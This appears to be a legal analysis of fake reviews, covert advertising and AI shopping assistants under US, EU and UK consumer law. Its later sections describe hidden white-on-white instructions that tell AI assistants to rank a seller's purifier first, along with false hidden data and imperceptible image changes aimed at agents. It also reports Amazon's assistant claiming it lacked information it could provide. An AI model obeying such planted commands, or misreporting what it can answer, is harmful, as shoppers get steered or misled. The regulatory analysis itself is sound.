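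The 2019 amendments also set a lower limit on the maximum fine when authorities in several countries take coordinated action. The maximum must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if the authorities can't find out the turnover. If the purifier company sells €2 million worth of purifiers a year in those countries, the maximum must be at least €80,000. When setting a fine, an authority should also consider what the company gained from the breach, how long the breach lasted and whether the company has done it before.

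The amendments also require that consumers harmed by an unfair practice have access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Each member state may set the conditions. Few buyers of a €200 purifier would go to court alone, especially if they first had to find out that the reviews were fake.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants tougher and more uniform rules. In *How to make online reviews more reliable* (2025), it called on the EU to update the law on reviews through the Digital Fairness Act and argued that fake reviews also harm honest competitors that use real ones.

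### The UK ban on fake and secretly paid reviews

The UK implemented the UCPD while it was an EU member state, and the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (DMCC Act) keeps the same three layers. Schedule 20 contains the UK blacklist. Paragraphs 12 and 25 correspond to items 11 and 22 of the EU blacklist, which cover paid editorial content and posing as a consumer. Paragraph 13, in force since 6 April 2025, is a new and much broader ban on dishonest reviews. Lewis Silkin's *DMCC Act 2024 and fake and misleading consumer reviews* (2025) explains that the CMA does not have to show that a blacklisted practice affects the average consumer's decisions.

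Paragraph 13 bans four things:

- submitting a fake review or one that conceals an incentive, or commissioning someone else to submit or write it,
- publishing reviews, or information derived from them, in a misleading way,
- publishing either without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, hidden incentives and false or misleading information, and
- offering traders services that do or facilitate the first two.

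A review is fake if it "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Writing includes "creating by any means", so it does not matter whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The CMA's guidance on the ban, *Fake reviews* (2025), gives the example of buying reviews that appear to be written by consumers but come from bots.

The definition of a consumer review is also wide. It covers reviews of a product, a trader or anything else relevant to a transactional decision, including those in blogs, videos and social media posts. According to the CMA, the writer doesn't have to be a consumer. Practice B could therefore fall under the ban on fake reviews. If the "best purifiers" site says its testers slept better with the company's model, but there were no testers, the article would describe an experience that nobody had.

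For practice C, paragraph 13 is far stricter than the US rule or the EU blacklist. A review conceals an incentive if someone commissioned it and this is not apparent. Commissioning includes "incentivising by any means". The purifier company therefore breaks the law if it pays a satisfied owner £20 for a forum post that does not mention the money, even if the owner's opinion is honest. The CMA doesn't have to show that any reader would have cared about the £20.

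The incentive can be a discount, a free product, a loan on good terms or an invitation to an event. A manager who asks an employee to review the company's product may also be commissioning a review. The disclosure must be prominent, so a label that appears only after clicking "learn more" is not enough. A seller can still email customers to ask for reviews if it doesn't try to influence what they write.

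### The duty on publishers of reviews

The third ban in paragraph 13 imposes a duty on anyone who publishes reviews, which includes making them available by any means. The CMA counts retailers, marketplaces, social media, search services and specialist review sites as publishers. Each must publish a policy that prohibits fake reviews, assess the risk that fake reviews appear, and take any further steps that are reasonable and proportionate to that risk.

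The duty extends to "consumer review information", which the Act defines as information derived from, or influenced by, consumer reviews. Star averages, review counts and rankings are examples. The CMA also mentions AI-generated review summaries, which a publisher should correct after finding fake reviews.

Practice A shows how this should work in a British online shop. Suppose the 400 fakes have raised the purifier's average from 4.2 to 4.3 stars. The shop's software should look for signs such as a sudden burst of praise, shared internet addresses, or groups of accounts that repeatedly review the same products. While the shop investigates, it should consider excluding the suspicious reviews from the star average. Once it concludes that they are fake, it must remove them, return the average to 4.2 and correct any AI summary that drew on them. It should also act against the seller, for example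 by adding a warning to the listing or banning the account.

The shop is not automatically liable if a fake review gets through. The Act requires reasonable and proportionate steps, because other people write the reviews and a publisher may display a fake inadvertently. But the CMA warns that fakes may indicate that the publisher isn't doing enough. A small company can't use a lack of staff or money as an excuse to do nothing. However, a shop that can match every review to a purchase may need to do less than a platform where anyone can post.

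A company that copies its reviews or ratings from another site also has this duty and can't delegate it. It may rely on the other site's checks only if it has examined them and has reasonable grounds for confidence in them. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive fake reviews*, evaluating the original site's policies and removal procedures may be a reasonable first step. The CMA (2026) says the same consumer protection rules apply to personal AI agents as to any other product, but the Act doesn't specify what checks an agent's provider would have to make.

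Publishers can also mislead shoppers with genuine reviews. The Act's examples include withholding negative reviews, displaying positive ones more prominently, and omitting relevant facts about how someone came to write a review. The CMA adds "catalogue abuse", its name for review hijacking. Sellers may combine reviews for two versions of a product only if buyers are likely to have materially the same experience of both. A ranking based on reviews is also misleading if sellers paid commissions to appear more prominently in it.

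### UK enforcement since 2025

Google and Amazon gave the CMA undertakings, which are formal promises to a regulator, in 2025. They did so under the older law, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. Google signed in January 2025 and committed to better processes against fake reviews and to sanctions for businesses that benefit from them, according to Taylor Wessing's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026). The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* describes the changes at both companies as stronger systems for finding and removing fakes, tough sanctions for repeat offenders and easier ways to report suspicious reviews.

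These undertakings are few, but they matter because Google and Amazon display reviews for a huge range of businesses and products. Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies have improved their processes as promised, and the companies' totals of blocked reviews don't show how many fakes remain.

After paragraph 13 took effect, the CMA gave businesses three months to comply before it would enforce the new rules on fake reviews. It examined more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 of them in July 2025. According to its *Online consumer reviews*, the CMA asked recipients to explain what they had changed or would change. It later reported that 90% had made changes and 75% said they understood the rules better. Those figures suggest that many publishers had not been complying fully and that a letter was enough to make them act, but they don't show whether shoppers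 now see fewer fake reviews.

In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies, its first formal cases about reviews under the DMCC Act. They cover how companies obtain reviews, decide which to publish and turn them into ratings:

| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car sales site | Whether some one-star reviews were missing from its platform and its star ratings |
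| Feefo, a review service | Its moderation of those one-star reviews |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Just Eat, a food delivery platform | Whether its system inflated the ratings of certain restaurants and grocers |
| Pasta Evangelists, a food company | Whether it offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps |

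The CMA has not concluded that any of the five businesses broke the law, and it repeats this caution on its case page, *Feefo* (2026). The purifier company bought reviews from a broker, but none of the five is accused of doing so. The CMA chose established businesses that it can identify and question, and their alleged conduct affects many shoppers. Just Eat has 19 million UK customers, and Feefo provides reviews for more than 6,500 brands. The Autotrader and Feefo cases may clarify how responsibility is divided when one company moderates reviews and another displays them.

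The CMA can decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. The maximum fine would be about £32.6 million for Dignity, which reported a turnover of £326.3 million, and about £3.3 million for Pasta Evangelists, with a turnover of £33.2 million. A company that breaks an undertaking under the new regime risks a further fine of up to 5% of turnover.

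All five cases were still open on 14 October 2026, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update "in the coming months". The CMA had expected to give one in September. It has used its new powers successfully in other areas. Cochrane, who leads the CMA's consumer protection work, reports fines of over £11.8 million since April 2026 and seven settled cases. The settlements she lists concern online pricing, where a regulator can compare the advertised price with the final one. Proving that a rating is misleading takes more work, because the CMA needs to know which reviews the company received and what it did with them.

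### Differences from the US rule

The next table compares the US Consumer Review Rule with the EU and UK blacklists. Conduct outside the rule or a blacklist may still break the general bans on deceptive or misleading practices.

| Conduct | US rule | EU blacklist | UK blacklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly paying an honest owner for a forum post | Not covered, unless the owner is an insider | Uncertain | Banned |
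| Displaying customers' reviews without checking for fakes | Exempt | Banned if the site says they come from real buyers | Banned where there is a risk of fakes |
| Making complaints less prominent than praise | Not covered | Possibly covered | Banned |
| Reusing reviews of a materially different product | Not covered | Probably covered | Banned |
| Selling positions in a ranking | Covered only if the site falsely poses as independent and ranks its owner's products | Banned in search results unless disclosed | Banned if the ranking draws on reviews |
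| Openly paying for reviews that must be positive | Banned | Not named | Not clearly banned |
| Buying fake followers to exaggerate commercial influence | Banned | Possibly covered | Not named |

A British shop that left complaints out of an AI summary of its reviews would probably be publishing consumer review information in a misleading way, even if the full reviews remained on the page.

US law is stricter about paying for positive reviews. Section 465.4 of the US rule bars sellers from making payment depend on a positive review, even if the customer is genuine and discloses the payment. The CMA allows incentives if the review reflects the writer's experience and the incentive is clearly disclosed. A British seller who openly paid only for five-star reviews could argue that each review was honest, although the average rating might still be misleading.

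The CMA is also more lenient than the FTC about prize draws. It considers a prize draw unlikely to count as commissioning, because a draw doesn't guarantee the reviewer any benefit.

Neither blacklist includes practice D, the hidden text telling AI agents to choose the purifier. An authority would have to use the more general rules, which depend on how a practice affects the average consumer's decision. It is unclear how that test applies when only an agent reads the text.

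US penalties depend on the number of violations, while the maximum UK fine depends on the size of the company. If the purifier company has worldwide sales of £5 million, the CMA can fine it up to £500,000, however many fake reviews it bought. The FTC must also prove knowledge to get a civil penalty. Paragraph 13 doesn't require this, so a British seller can be fined for commissioning fake reviews carelessly as well as deliberately.

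## When an AI system repeats a fake review or hidden advertisement

The purifier company's bought reviews (practice A), disguised comparison site (B) and secretly paid forum posts (C) are illegal whether or not a chatbot repeats them, and a regulator can usually prove its case without mentioning AI. But a chatbot can create further problems by repeating a claim to people who never see its source, or by dropping the label from an advertisement that the seller had lawfully labeled.

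### When the seller breaks the law

Suppose the company orders its 400 fake reviews on 1 March, the broker's accounts post them by 10 March, and a chatbot first reads them on 20 March. The company breaks the law before the chatbot reads any of them. In the EU and the UK, it does so on 1 March, because both blacklists ban commissioning fake reviews. Under the US rule, it does so by 10 March, because a text counts as a consumer review only once a site has published it.

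The disguised comparison site breaks the US rule as soon as it goes online with a material false claim to be independent. An EU or UK authority may have to show that the claim is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, but it can rely on the claim's effect on people who visit the site, so it doesn't need to show that a chatbot repeated the claim either.

For practice C, the date of the breach depends on which law applies. In the UK, the company is in breach when it commissions the post. In the US and EU, the tests concern likely effects on readers, so the breach is complete once the post appears in a forum that people read.

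If the company paid for the posts because chatbots search forums, the people who use those chatbots were its intended audience. An email from the company asking for posts that ChatGPT will pick up would be very good evidence of this. That would help the regulator if the company argued, as it might, that hardly anyone read the thread. In Winsted Hosiery, an old US case, a company's false wool labels similarly reached shoppers through retailers.

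### Reach, context and apparent neutrality

A forum post normally reaches the people who open the thread. A chatbot can repeat it to anyone who asks about purifiers, but won't repeat it to everyone who asks. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning. With the Gemini models, every rewording changed which websites the answer cited. This makes it hard to count how many people received the purifier company's claim. That number affects refunds and the size of a fine, but not whether the company broke the law.

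When a chatbot repeats a forum post, it also leaves out context. A forum reader can find that the poster's account has praised the same purifier in nine other threads, but the chatbot's user sees only that owners report fewer allergy symptoms.

The unlabelled text in an AI assistant's answer looks neutral, partly because AI companies are careful with the ads they sell themselves. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the first ads in AI assistants are clearly labelled units, and OpenAI states that ads are visually separate from ChatGPT's response and do not influence it. A user could easily conclude that the unlabelled text contains no advertising, but OpenAI's assurance covers only the ads OpenAI sells, not praise that a purifier company bought in a forum.

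A chatbot's answer is more like the talk show in the FTC's example of the paid tennis player than like a commercial, because chatbot users, like the show's viewers, have little reason to expect a hidden payment behind a recommendation.

### Labels that disappear in a summary

Now suppose the company obeys the law. It pays an owner £20, and her forum post begins, "The manufacturer paid me £20 to write this." She then praises the quiet fan. A chatbot reads the post and tells a shopper that owners find the purifier quiet.

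The company probably disclosed the payment clearly enough in all three jurisdictions, because the existing standards concern what a person sees in the post. It would be harsh to punish the company for what an unrelated chatbot left out. But if the company had put the label in an image and the praise in plain text, expecting software to pick up only the text, a regulator could make the untested argument that the disclosure was never clear to the audience the company wanted to reach.

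The summary leaves out something the shopper would want to know. Responsibility for this new omission depends on who runs the software. If it is the purifier company's own chatbot, the company should have to repeat the label, because the chatbot's summary is much like a repost. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, considered reposts after Haleon challenged a rival's influencer advertising. According to Perkins Coie's account of the decision, a brand cannot repost paid influencer content without disclosing the payment.

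The law is harder to apply to an independent chatbot. The AI company produced the sentence, but it usually has no material connection to the purifier company, and the Endorsement Guides focus on people who have one. The FTC would have to argue that the answer itself deceives by omission. The UK ban on publishing reviews in a misleading way offers a more direct route because it also covers information derived from reviews, but the CMA would first have to establish that the AI company is a publisher.

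In a proposed US class action, buyers of children's sunscreen allege that the products contain lead and that Amazon's assistant failed to disclose ingredient details, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Amazon-Rufus-AI-Lawsuit-May-2026* (2026). The case concerns ingredients rather than paid reviews, but the buyers also treat information missing from an AI answer as the company's omission.

A disclosure is more likely to survive if it is part of the text that the software summarises. National Law Review advises influencers not to rely only on Instagram's "Paid Partnership" tool and to put the disclosure in the post or video itself. That advice is meant for human viewers, but a tag outside the text is presumably easy for software to miss too.

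The disclosure should also name the sponsor. Davis+Gilbert describes an NAD decision about posts by Travel + Leisure, US Weekly and another publisher that promoted Cariuma sneakers under the label "sponsored". NAD found the label insufficient because readers might not know whether the brand or the publisher had sponsored the post. The problem gets worse when a chatbot repeats the word "sponsored" without the context of the original page. A disclosure in the same sentence as the opinion, such as "The manufacturer paid me £20 to review this fan, and I find it quiet", is about as hard to lose as a disclosure can be, but a chatbot can still shorten it to "quiet fan".

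Since sellers can't control the summary, Wen, Zhang and colleagues want AI companies to add labels to the answer. A label would appear only if a source used for the answer carried a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. They consider the objections that any labelling system will miss some advertising or mark some innocent content, and that labels can lower trust in accurate information. They reply that AI companies should use only unambiguous signals, test the wording on users, and tell them that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong.

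The proposal would preserve honest disclosures, but it wouldn't detect practice C. A secretly paid post has no affiliate link or sponsorship tag, so the chatbot would label the honest owner's post but not the purifier company's posts, which would then look more trustworthy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues recognise that sellers who hide their motives can outperform those who advertise openly. They want AI companies to rank covert promotion lower, but the companies would first have to detect it.

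### Comparison pages written for chatbots

Marketers have noticed that chatbots often use lists as sources. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, studied 26,283 source URLs for Ahrefs, a search marketing company. Recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page in ChatGPT's sources, including lists in which recommended brands ranked themselves first.

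Peec AI, another marketing firm, examined 232,000 citations of software lists on six AI services between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% were to lists whose publisher ranked its own product first. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT and slightly over 10% for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, and an AI service can cite a list without recommending the publisher's product. Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* analyses 100 business-software-style "best" searches in Google's AI Overviews and argues that such a list may promote the publisher's rivals, because it has to name them too.

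Being written for chatbots does not make most of these pages illegal. The purifier company may honestly promote its own model by publishing a page that explains why it suits small bedrooms and gives accurate figures for noise and price. It may also hire a consultant to make the page easy to quote.

The company may also publish "The ten best air purifiers of 2026" on its own website, under its own logo, with its own model first. Visitors can see whose ranking it is, so the company isn't posing as independent. Describing laboratory tests that never took place would still be deceptive. When a chatbot reports that "a 2026 comparison" ranks the purifier first, it leaves out the disclosure that the logo provided, just as the other answer left out the £20. In this case an AI company can fix the problem fairly easily, because its software can check whether the publisher of a ranking also makes the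 top-ranked product.

Practice B is different because the site conceals that the company controls it, so it misleads human visitors too. In the US, competitors may also be able to sue. Bona Law explains that only the FTC can enforce the Consumer Review Rule, so a competitor would normally use state law or the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets businesses sue over false advertising. An undisclosed payment does not automatically support a Lanham Act claim, because the competitor must identify a false or misleading representation. A false claim of independence is often the best candidate, so a rival purifier maker would have a better case against the company's fake comparison site than against its paid forum posts.

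A court has already declined to dismiss a comparable claim against a referral site. *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community* (2025) describes a suit by Cedar, which runs housing for older people, against the referral service Caring. Caring had a page tailored to one of Cedar's communities, but people who clicked "Request Tour" reached Caring's representatives, who directed them to communities in Caring's network.

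Some businesses now run many ranking sites. Listicle Liaison has 13 review and ranking publications, which it promotes as sources that AI systems cite in its press release *AI Search Cites Listicles Over Brand Websites* (2026). Nothing in the release establishes that the company broke the law. Whether such a network is legal depends on whether companies pay for their positions and, if so, whether readers can tell.

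### Summaries that mix real and fake reviews

A summary can accurately describe the reviews on a page and still mislead if some of them are fake. Suppose 500 of the purifier's genuine reviews mention pollen, and 200 of those (40%) say the machine helped. A fair summary would be that customers disagree. But all 400 fake reviews say it helped with pollen, which raises the favourable share to 600 of 900, or 67%. The shop's software counts correctly and writes that most customers who mention pollen notice an improvement, a claim that no individual reviewer made.

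The company is liable for the fake reviews whether or not they changed the summary. Their effect on the summary matters more when a regulator seeks refunds or a buyer tries to prove a loss. Anyone with the data can measure the effect on a star average by removing the fakes and recalculating. To measure it for a written summary, an investigator would have to run the software many times with and without the fakes, because the wording may vary between runs. Some sentences would be the same without the fakes, such as a statement that the fan was quiet, if genuine customers also said so.

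Reviews that openly disclose a reward can also distort a summary. A written summary that relies heavily on them should have a note beside it, like the one the FTC expects beside an inflated star average.

### False "Made in USA" claims at Amazon and Walmart

A shop's own assistant may be able to recognise a seller's false claim and still not warn shoppers. In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026), at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, looked at Amazon and Walmart products that had "Made in USA" in the title or listing but gave the origin as another country or "imported". They asked the shops' assistants, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky, about the products' origins and these contradictions.

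Both assistants could detect the mismatches, but neither company was using this ability to police its listings. According to PPC Land, Amazon had even presented a batch of T-shirts as US-made in a comparison chart, and Alexa's response identified this as an error.

Alexa was also inconsistent about which questions it would answer. Baratta (2026) reports that when the researchers asked for fly-fishing reels "Made in the USA", Alexa replied that it had no access to that information. It offered a wide selection when they dropped the condition, and it found American reels when they asked for reels "in USA". It answered equivalent questions about products "Made in China" normally. PPC Land reports that the Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern.

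*Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026) quotes the study's researchers as saying that they found "dozens of fraudulently-labeled products", worth thousands of dollars in total, and ran out of time before they ran out of examples. Meyer and Harris conclude that this fraud appears to be common. Dozens of examples make that plausible but don't show what share of "Made in USA" listings is false.

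The evidence about motive is weaker still. Meyer and Harris rely partly on the assistants' own explanations. According to Godoy (2026), when Sparky was asked why Walmart doesn't flag suspicious claims, it said that the FTC usually pursues manufacturers and added, "That's a business calculation, not a legal justification." A language model can produce a plausible account of its owner's motives without any information about them. *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers* reports that Amazon told FOX 29 it does not intentionally withhold information about origin. Legal caution could also explain the pattern, since a false "Made in USA" claim can bring civil penalties under an FTC rule. Lina Khan, who leads the center, sued Amazon when she chaired the FTC, which is another reason to be careful with claims about the company's motives.

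Like the purifier company's fake reviews, the sellers' false labels were unlawful before either assistant read them. Whether the retailers also broke the law is less clear. In July 2025 the FTC sent Amazon and Walmart letters identifying sellers who might be making false claims, so both retailers knew of the problem, but PPC Land notes that the FTC did not assess in those letters whether the retailers themselves had broken the law. The Lyon Firm's *False Made in USA Advertising Claims Linked to AI Shopping Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers looking for clients, suggests several grounds for suing but acknowledges that neither retailer has been found liable.

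The study also provides little evidence of how well an assistant could catch practice A. Unlike a false origin label, which contradicts another line in the same listing, a fake review that praises a quiet fan usually contradicts nothing.

### The argument that people already distrust chatbots

A seller could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so no reasonable person would buy a purifier on a chatbot's word alone. EU and UK law might seem to support this argument, because both assume that the average consumer is observant and circumspect. It does not help the seller with practice A, because a regulator can prove that breach without any evidence about chatbot users. It matters more for practice C in the US and the EU, and for lost labels.

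A German court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links in an AI overview and knew not to trust AI information blindly, according to Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW. Google was defending false claims in an overview. The judges held that the overview was a self-contained statement and that nothing in it warned readers that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. The defendant was an AI company, but a seller who relied on users' scepticism would face the same objection.

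Secretly paid posts allow a better answer. People who expect chatbots to make mistakes may not expect advertising. A chatbot that summarises a paid post accurately has made no mistake, and a careful user who follows the link will find that the post doesn't disclose the payment either.

The seller's argument is stronger when the original page has a clear label, because readers could see it with one click. Even then, the FTC's view is that a later correction may not cure a deceptive first contact. Whether the seller is responsible for that contact remains an open question.

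In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Rory Van Loo suggests that consumers may trust shopping agents more because they see them as helpers, and that the law may need to recognise this extra vulnerability. Mark Bartholomew, also a law professor, thinks agents could instead protect people from tricks such as "trending now" labels. Both may be right, since an agent could ignore a price ending in 99 cents and still repeat a paid forum post.

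Proving what consumers understood will be harder than with television advertising, because chatbot users don't all see the same words. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant whom Bloomberg Law interviewed about targeted advertising, expects courts to need more consumer surveys as audiences fragment. A survey about a chatbot would have to test a range of answers, since the chatbot may never repeat the one that misled a particular buyer.

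### Cases about content planted for AI answers

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have decided a case about a seller who planted reviews, rankings or posts to influence AI answers. In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, but PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the concern as alleged political bias, not planted content.

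The practice has had more publicity in China. For the March 2026 television exposé, an industry insider used optimisation software sold openly online to promote a nonexistent smartwatch called the Apollo-9 (China Media Project, 2026). GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* interprets the programme as a sign of new attention from regulators.

A Chinese court has also ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan, about $14,700, over an AI tool that generates recommendation posts, according to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). That was an unfair competition case about posts written for human readers, so it doesn't settle how Chinese law treats content planted for chatbots.

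The nearest US case involves search engines. Montway, which transports cars, accuses its rival Nexus of building more than 2,350 spam links to Montway's website to lower its search ranking. On 2 June 2026, Judge Matthew Kennelly allowed Montway's false advertising claim under the Lanham Act to proceed. Relevant Audience's *US Judge Lets Toxic Backlink Sabotage Claim Proceed as False Advertising* stresses that he decided only that the complaint describes a claim the law recognises, not that Nexus did anything wrong. The alleged links were meant to influence ranking software, and shoppers had no reason to read them.

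## When only software reads the deceptive content

In practice D, the purifier company hides an instruction on its product page, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to put its model first in any comparison. None of the specific bans on fake reviews and disguised advertising covers this, so a regulator would have to use the general tests of deception and unfairness. Those tests probably apply when the hidden text changes a recommendation that a person then reads. They are harder to apply when an agent buys without asking the shopper, or when the hidden text is an instruction rather than a false claim.

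### True data, false data and instructions

Hiding text from view isn't wrong in itself. If a machine-readable field on the page correctly states that the purifier makes 31 decibels of noise at its lowest speed, the field helps shoppers even though they won't look at it. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, advise companies to screen incoming documents for hidden text but note that accessibility layers can be legitimate.

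The same field is false data if the purifier actually makes 48 decibels. A hidden sentence claiming that 12,000 owners rate the purifier 4.9 stars is also false data. False data can also be an image. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes changes to an image that people cannot perceive but that alter how software classifies it. In principle, a company could alter a photo of its purifier so that an agent detects a safety seal that isn't there.

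Hidden text can include instructions to software, such as "choose this purifier", but a lot of it contains none. Search Engine Journal reports that Mohan Zhang and co-authors studied 196,682 résumés and found hidden text aimed at screening software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these insertions were blocks of keywords without any command. Such keywords are data, which is true if the applicant has the skill and false if the skill is invented. If sellers behave like job applicants, a regulator who searches shop pages only for commands will miss most of the hidden text.

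Some instructions also imply a fact. Text that imitates a message from the assistant's operator falsely implies that the operator sent it, so it is easier to treat as deception than a bare instruction like "choose this purifier".

### The argument that the law does not apply

The company's lawyer would probably argue first that the hidden line never reached a consumer. The US, EU and UK tests all depend on an effect on consumers, but only the assistant received the line. The assistant is not a consumer, and it is doubtful that software can be misled in the sense the law intends. The line also makes no claim that could be false. If an agent buys the purifier without asking, the shopper may not have made a decision about it.

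The lawyer could add that consumers have to take some care of their own interests. Dickinson (2026), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, finds this expectation across countries and periods. People who let software shop for them accept some risk that it will choose badly.

Busch supports part of this argument. He writes that no EU provision protects agents themselves from manipulation, and he counts this among the most urgent gaps in the law. But the general rules may still apply even without a specific one.

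The argument is weakest where it treats the hidden line as the whole practice. The company wrote the line to change what assistants tell shoppers or buy for them. If the line works, a person gets a different recommendation and pays the company.

### Deception through the altered recommendation

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a quiet bedroom purifier under $200. The assistant would have recommended a rival's $170 model, but because of the hidden line it recommends the company's equally good $195 model as "the best match for your bedroom".

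The FTC could argue that planting the line is the deceptive practice and that it misleads the shopper through the recommendation. The shopper reasonably assumes that the assistant compared the products with the request, when it actually followed a seller's command. Most people would want to know this before paying, so it is material. The line is also good evidence that the company meant to deceive.

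The case is much easier when the hidden data is false. If the assistant reads the false noise figure and tells the shopper that the purifier makes 31 decibels, it passes the company's own false claim on to the shopper. In Winsted Hosiery, the Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible for its false wool labels even though most dealers no longer took such labels at face value. The assistant has no part in the deception, so the seller's responsibility should be at least as clear.

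US authorities have acted before against companies that reached people through code they couldn't see. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) places misleading user interfaces well within Section 5, but people can see an interface. Two older cases are closer to practice D.

According to the FTC, scammers in a 1999 case copied existing websites and inserted code that automatically sent visitors to adult sites. Visitors never saw the code, only its result. The FTC obtained a permanent injunction and default judgments against two defendants. Because those defendants did not contest the case, the default judgments are weak evidence of how a court would rule against a company that did.

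The other case concerned Google and Apple's Safari browser, which blocked certain tracking cookies by default. Google's advertising code bypassed the block by sending an invisible form that made Safari respond as if the user had interacted with Google. The State of Connecticut's *Connecticut, 36 Other States Reach $17M Settlement with Google* (2013) announced an agreement between Google, 37 states and the District of Columbia. Safari was acting for its users, much as a shopping agent does, and Google allegedly exploited the way it worked. But the settlement produced no ruling. The FTC's own case over the same conduct ended in a $22.5 million penalty in 2012, but it relied on what Google had told Safari users about tracking, and practice D involves no such statement to people.

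The FTC would also need evidence that the line is likely to change recommendations. An investigator could submit the same request 200 times with the line on the page and 200 times without it. If the assistant chose the company's purifier 110 times with the line and 30 times without it, that would be strong evidence of an effect. If no widely used assistant responded to the line, the practice would probably not be "likely to mislead" anyone, even if it was dishonest.

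### The company's silence about the line

Section 5 also covers omissions, and the company didn't tell shoppers about the line. But silence alone is often not deceptive under US law, which is partly why the FTC used unfairness to require disclosure of insulation test results. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found something the company said or implied that its silence made misleading. It could argue that a product page implies that the visible text is the seller's whole message, but probably few shoppers have ever thought about that.

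*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes a better omission argument about platforms that may secretly slow down or refuse agents their users have authorised. Users who knew this might subscribe to another platform, so not telling them could be a material omission. A platform can tell its own subscribers how it treats their agents, but the purifier company has no comparable way to reach shoppers who never visit its page. A notice there that the page contains commands for AI systems would not protect them.

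The omission theory may be somewhat stronger in the UK. According to Lewis Silkin, the DMCC Act removes the need to show that an omission affected a consumer's decision if the missing information is material to an invitation to purchase, such as a page showing a product and its price. The CMA would still have to show that the existence of a hidden command is material information, and the obvious examples of such information are more basic, such as the total price.

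### The three parts of unfairness

The unfairness test suits a bare instruction better than the deception test does, because an unfair practice doesn't have to involve a false statement. The FTC would have to prove all three parts of the unfairness test.

**Substantial injury.** In the example, each shopper pays $25 more for an equally good purifier. If the line changes 2,000 purchases a year, shoppers lose $50,000 a year in total. The FTC has long accepted that a small loss to each of many people can be substantial. But it would need to estimate how many purchases the line changed and what those shoppers would have bought otherwise. If the rival's model cost the same and worked equally well, the FTC would have little injury to prove, even though the shoppers didn't get the comparison they had asked for.

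The injury is much clearer if the text makes an agent order a purifier that its user never wanted, because the user loses $195. A federal court held in 2016 that Amazon had unfairly charged parents for in-app purchases their children made without the parents' informed consent. An agent isn't a child, but in both situations the account holder gets the bill for a purchase that someone or something else made.

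The **not reasonably avoidable** part of the test favours the FTC. The shopper can't see the line and may never open the page. Bush and Gray recommend that companies compare the visible version of a document with the text extracted from it, or paste it as plain text. A law firm can do that with a contract, but nobody will do it with 30 product pages to buy one purifier. The company could reply that shoppers can avoid the harm by not using an assistant, or by choosing one with better defences. But shoppers have no practical way to tell which assistants have better defences, and Bush and Gray note that no technique within the models reliably stops every injection.

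The benefits of a hidden command to choose one purifier don't outweigh the injury. The command gives neither the shopper nor the assistant any useful information, and it harms competition because honest sellers lose sales unless they plant commands too. The same balancing test would not prohibit truthful machine-readable data, which helps people find what they want.

Hidden instructions can have a legitimate purpose. Search Engine Journal describes experiments by Federico Torrielli and colleagues, who tested hidden text meant to catch academic reviewers using AI against the rules. One version made the AI system refuse the task, and another made it insert an invisible watermark. A shop might also hide text to expose software that copies its pages without permission. The third part of the test allows the benefits of such uses to be weighed, whereas a flat ban on hidden instructions would prohibit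 these uses too.

The choice between deception and unfairness is closer for a hidden instruction than for fake reviews, because an unfairness claim avoids the argument over what the assistant told the shopper. The main obstacle to an unfairness claim is proving injury, which the commissioners also found to be a weakness in the Rytr complaint.

### Invisible metatags as advertising in BEST v Visys

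The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies only to commercial practices, so an EU authority would first have to show that the hidden line is one. The directive's very broad definition covers any act or representation by a trader directly connected with promoting a product to consumers, and expressly includes advertising. The best precedent for including text that only software reads is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology NV v Bert Peelaers, Visys NV* (2013), usually called BEST v Visys.

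BEST and Visys both made laser sorting machines. Visys put the names of BEST and its products into its website's metatags, keywords in a page's code that search engines read but visitors don't see. When a court official searched for "Best Laser Sorter" on Google's Belgian site in April 2008, Visys's website was the second result, after BEST's. BEST sued, and Belgium's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether using the metatags was "advertising" under the EU directives on misleading and comparative advertising.

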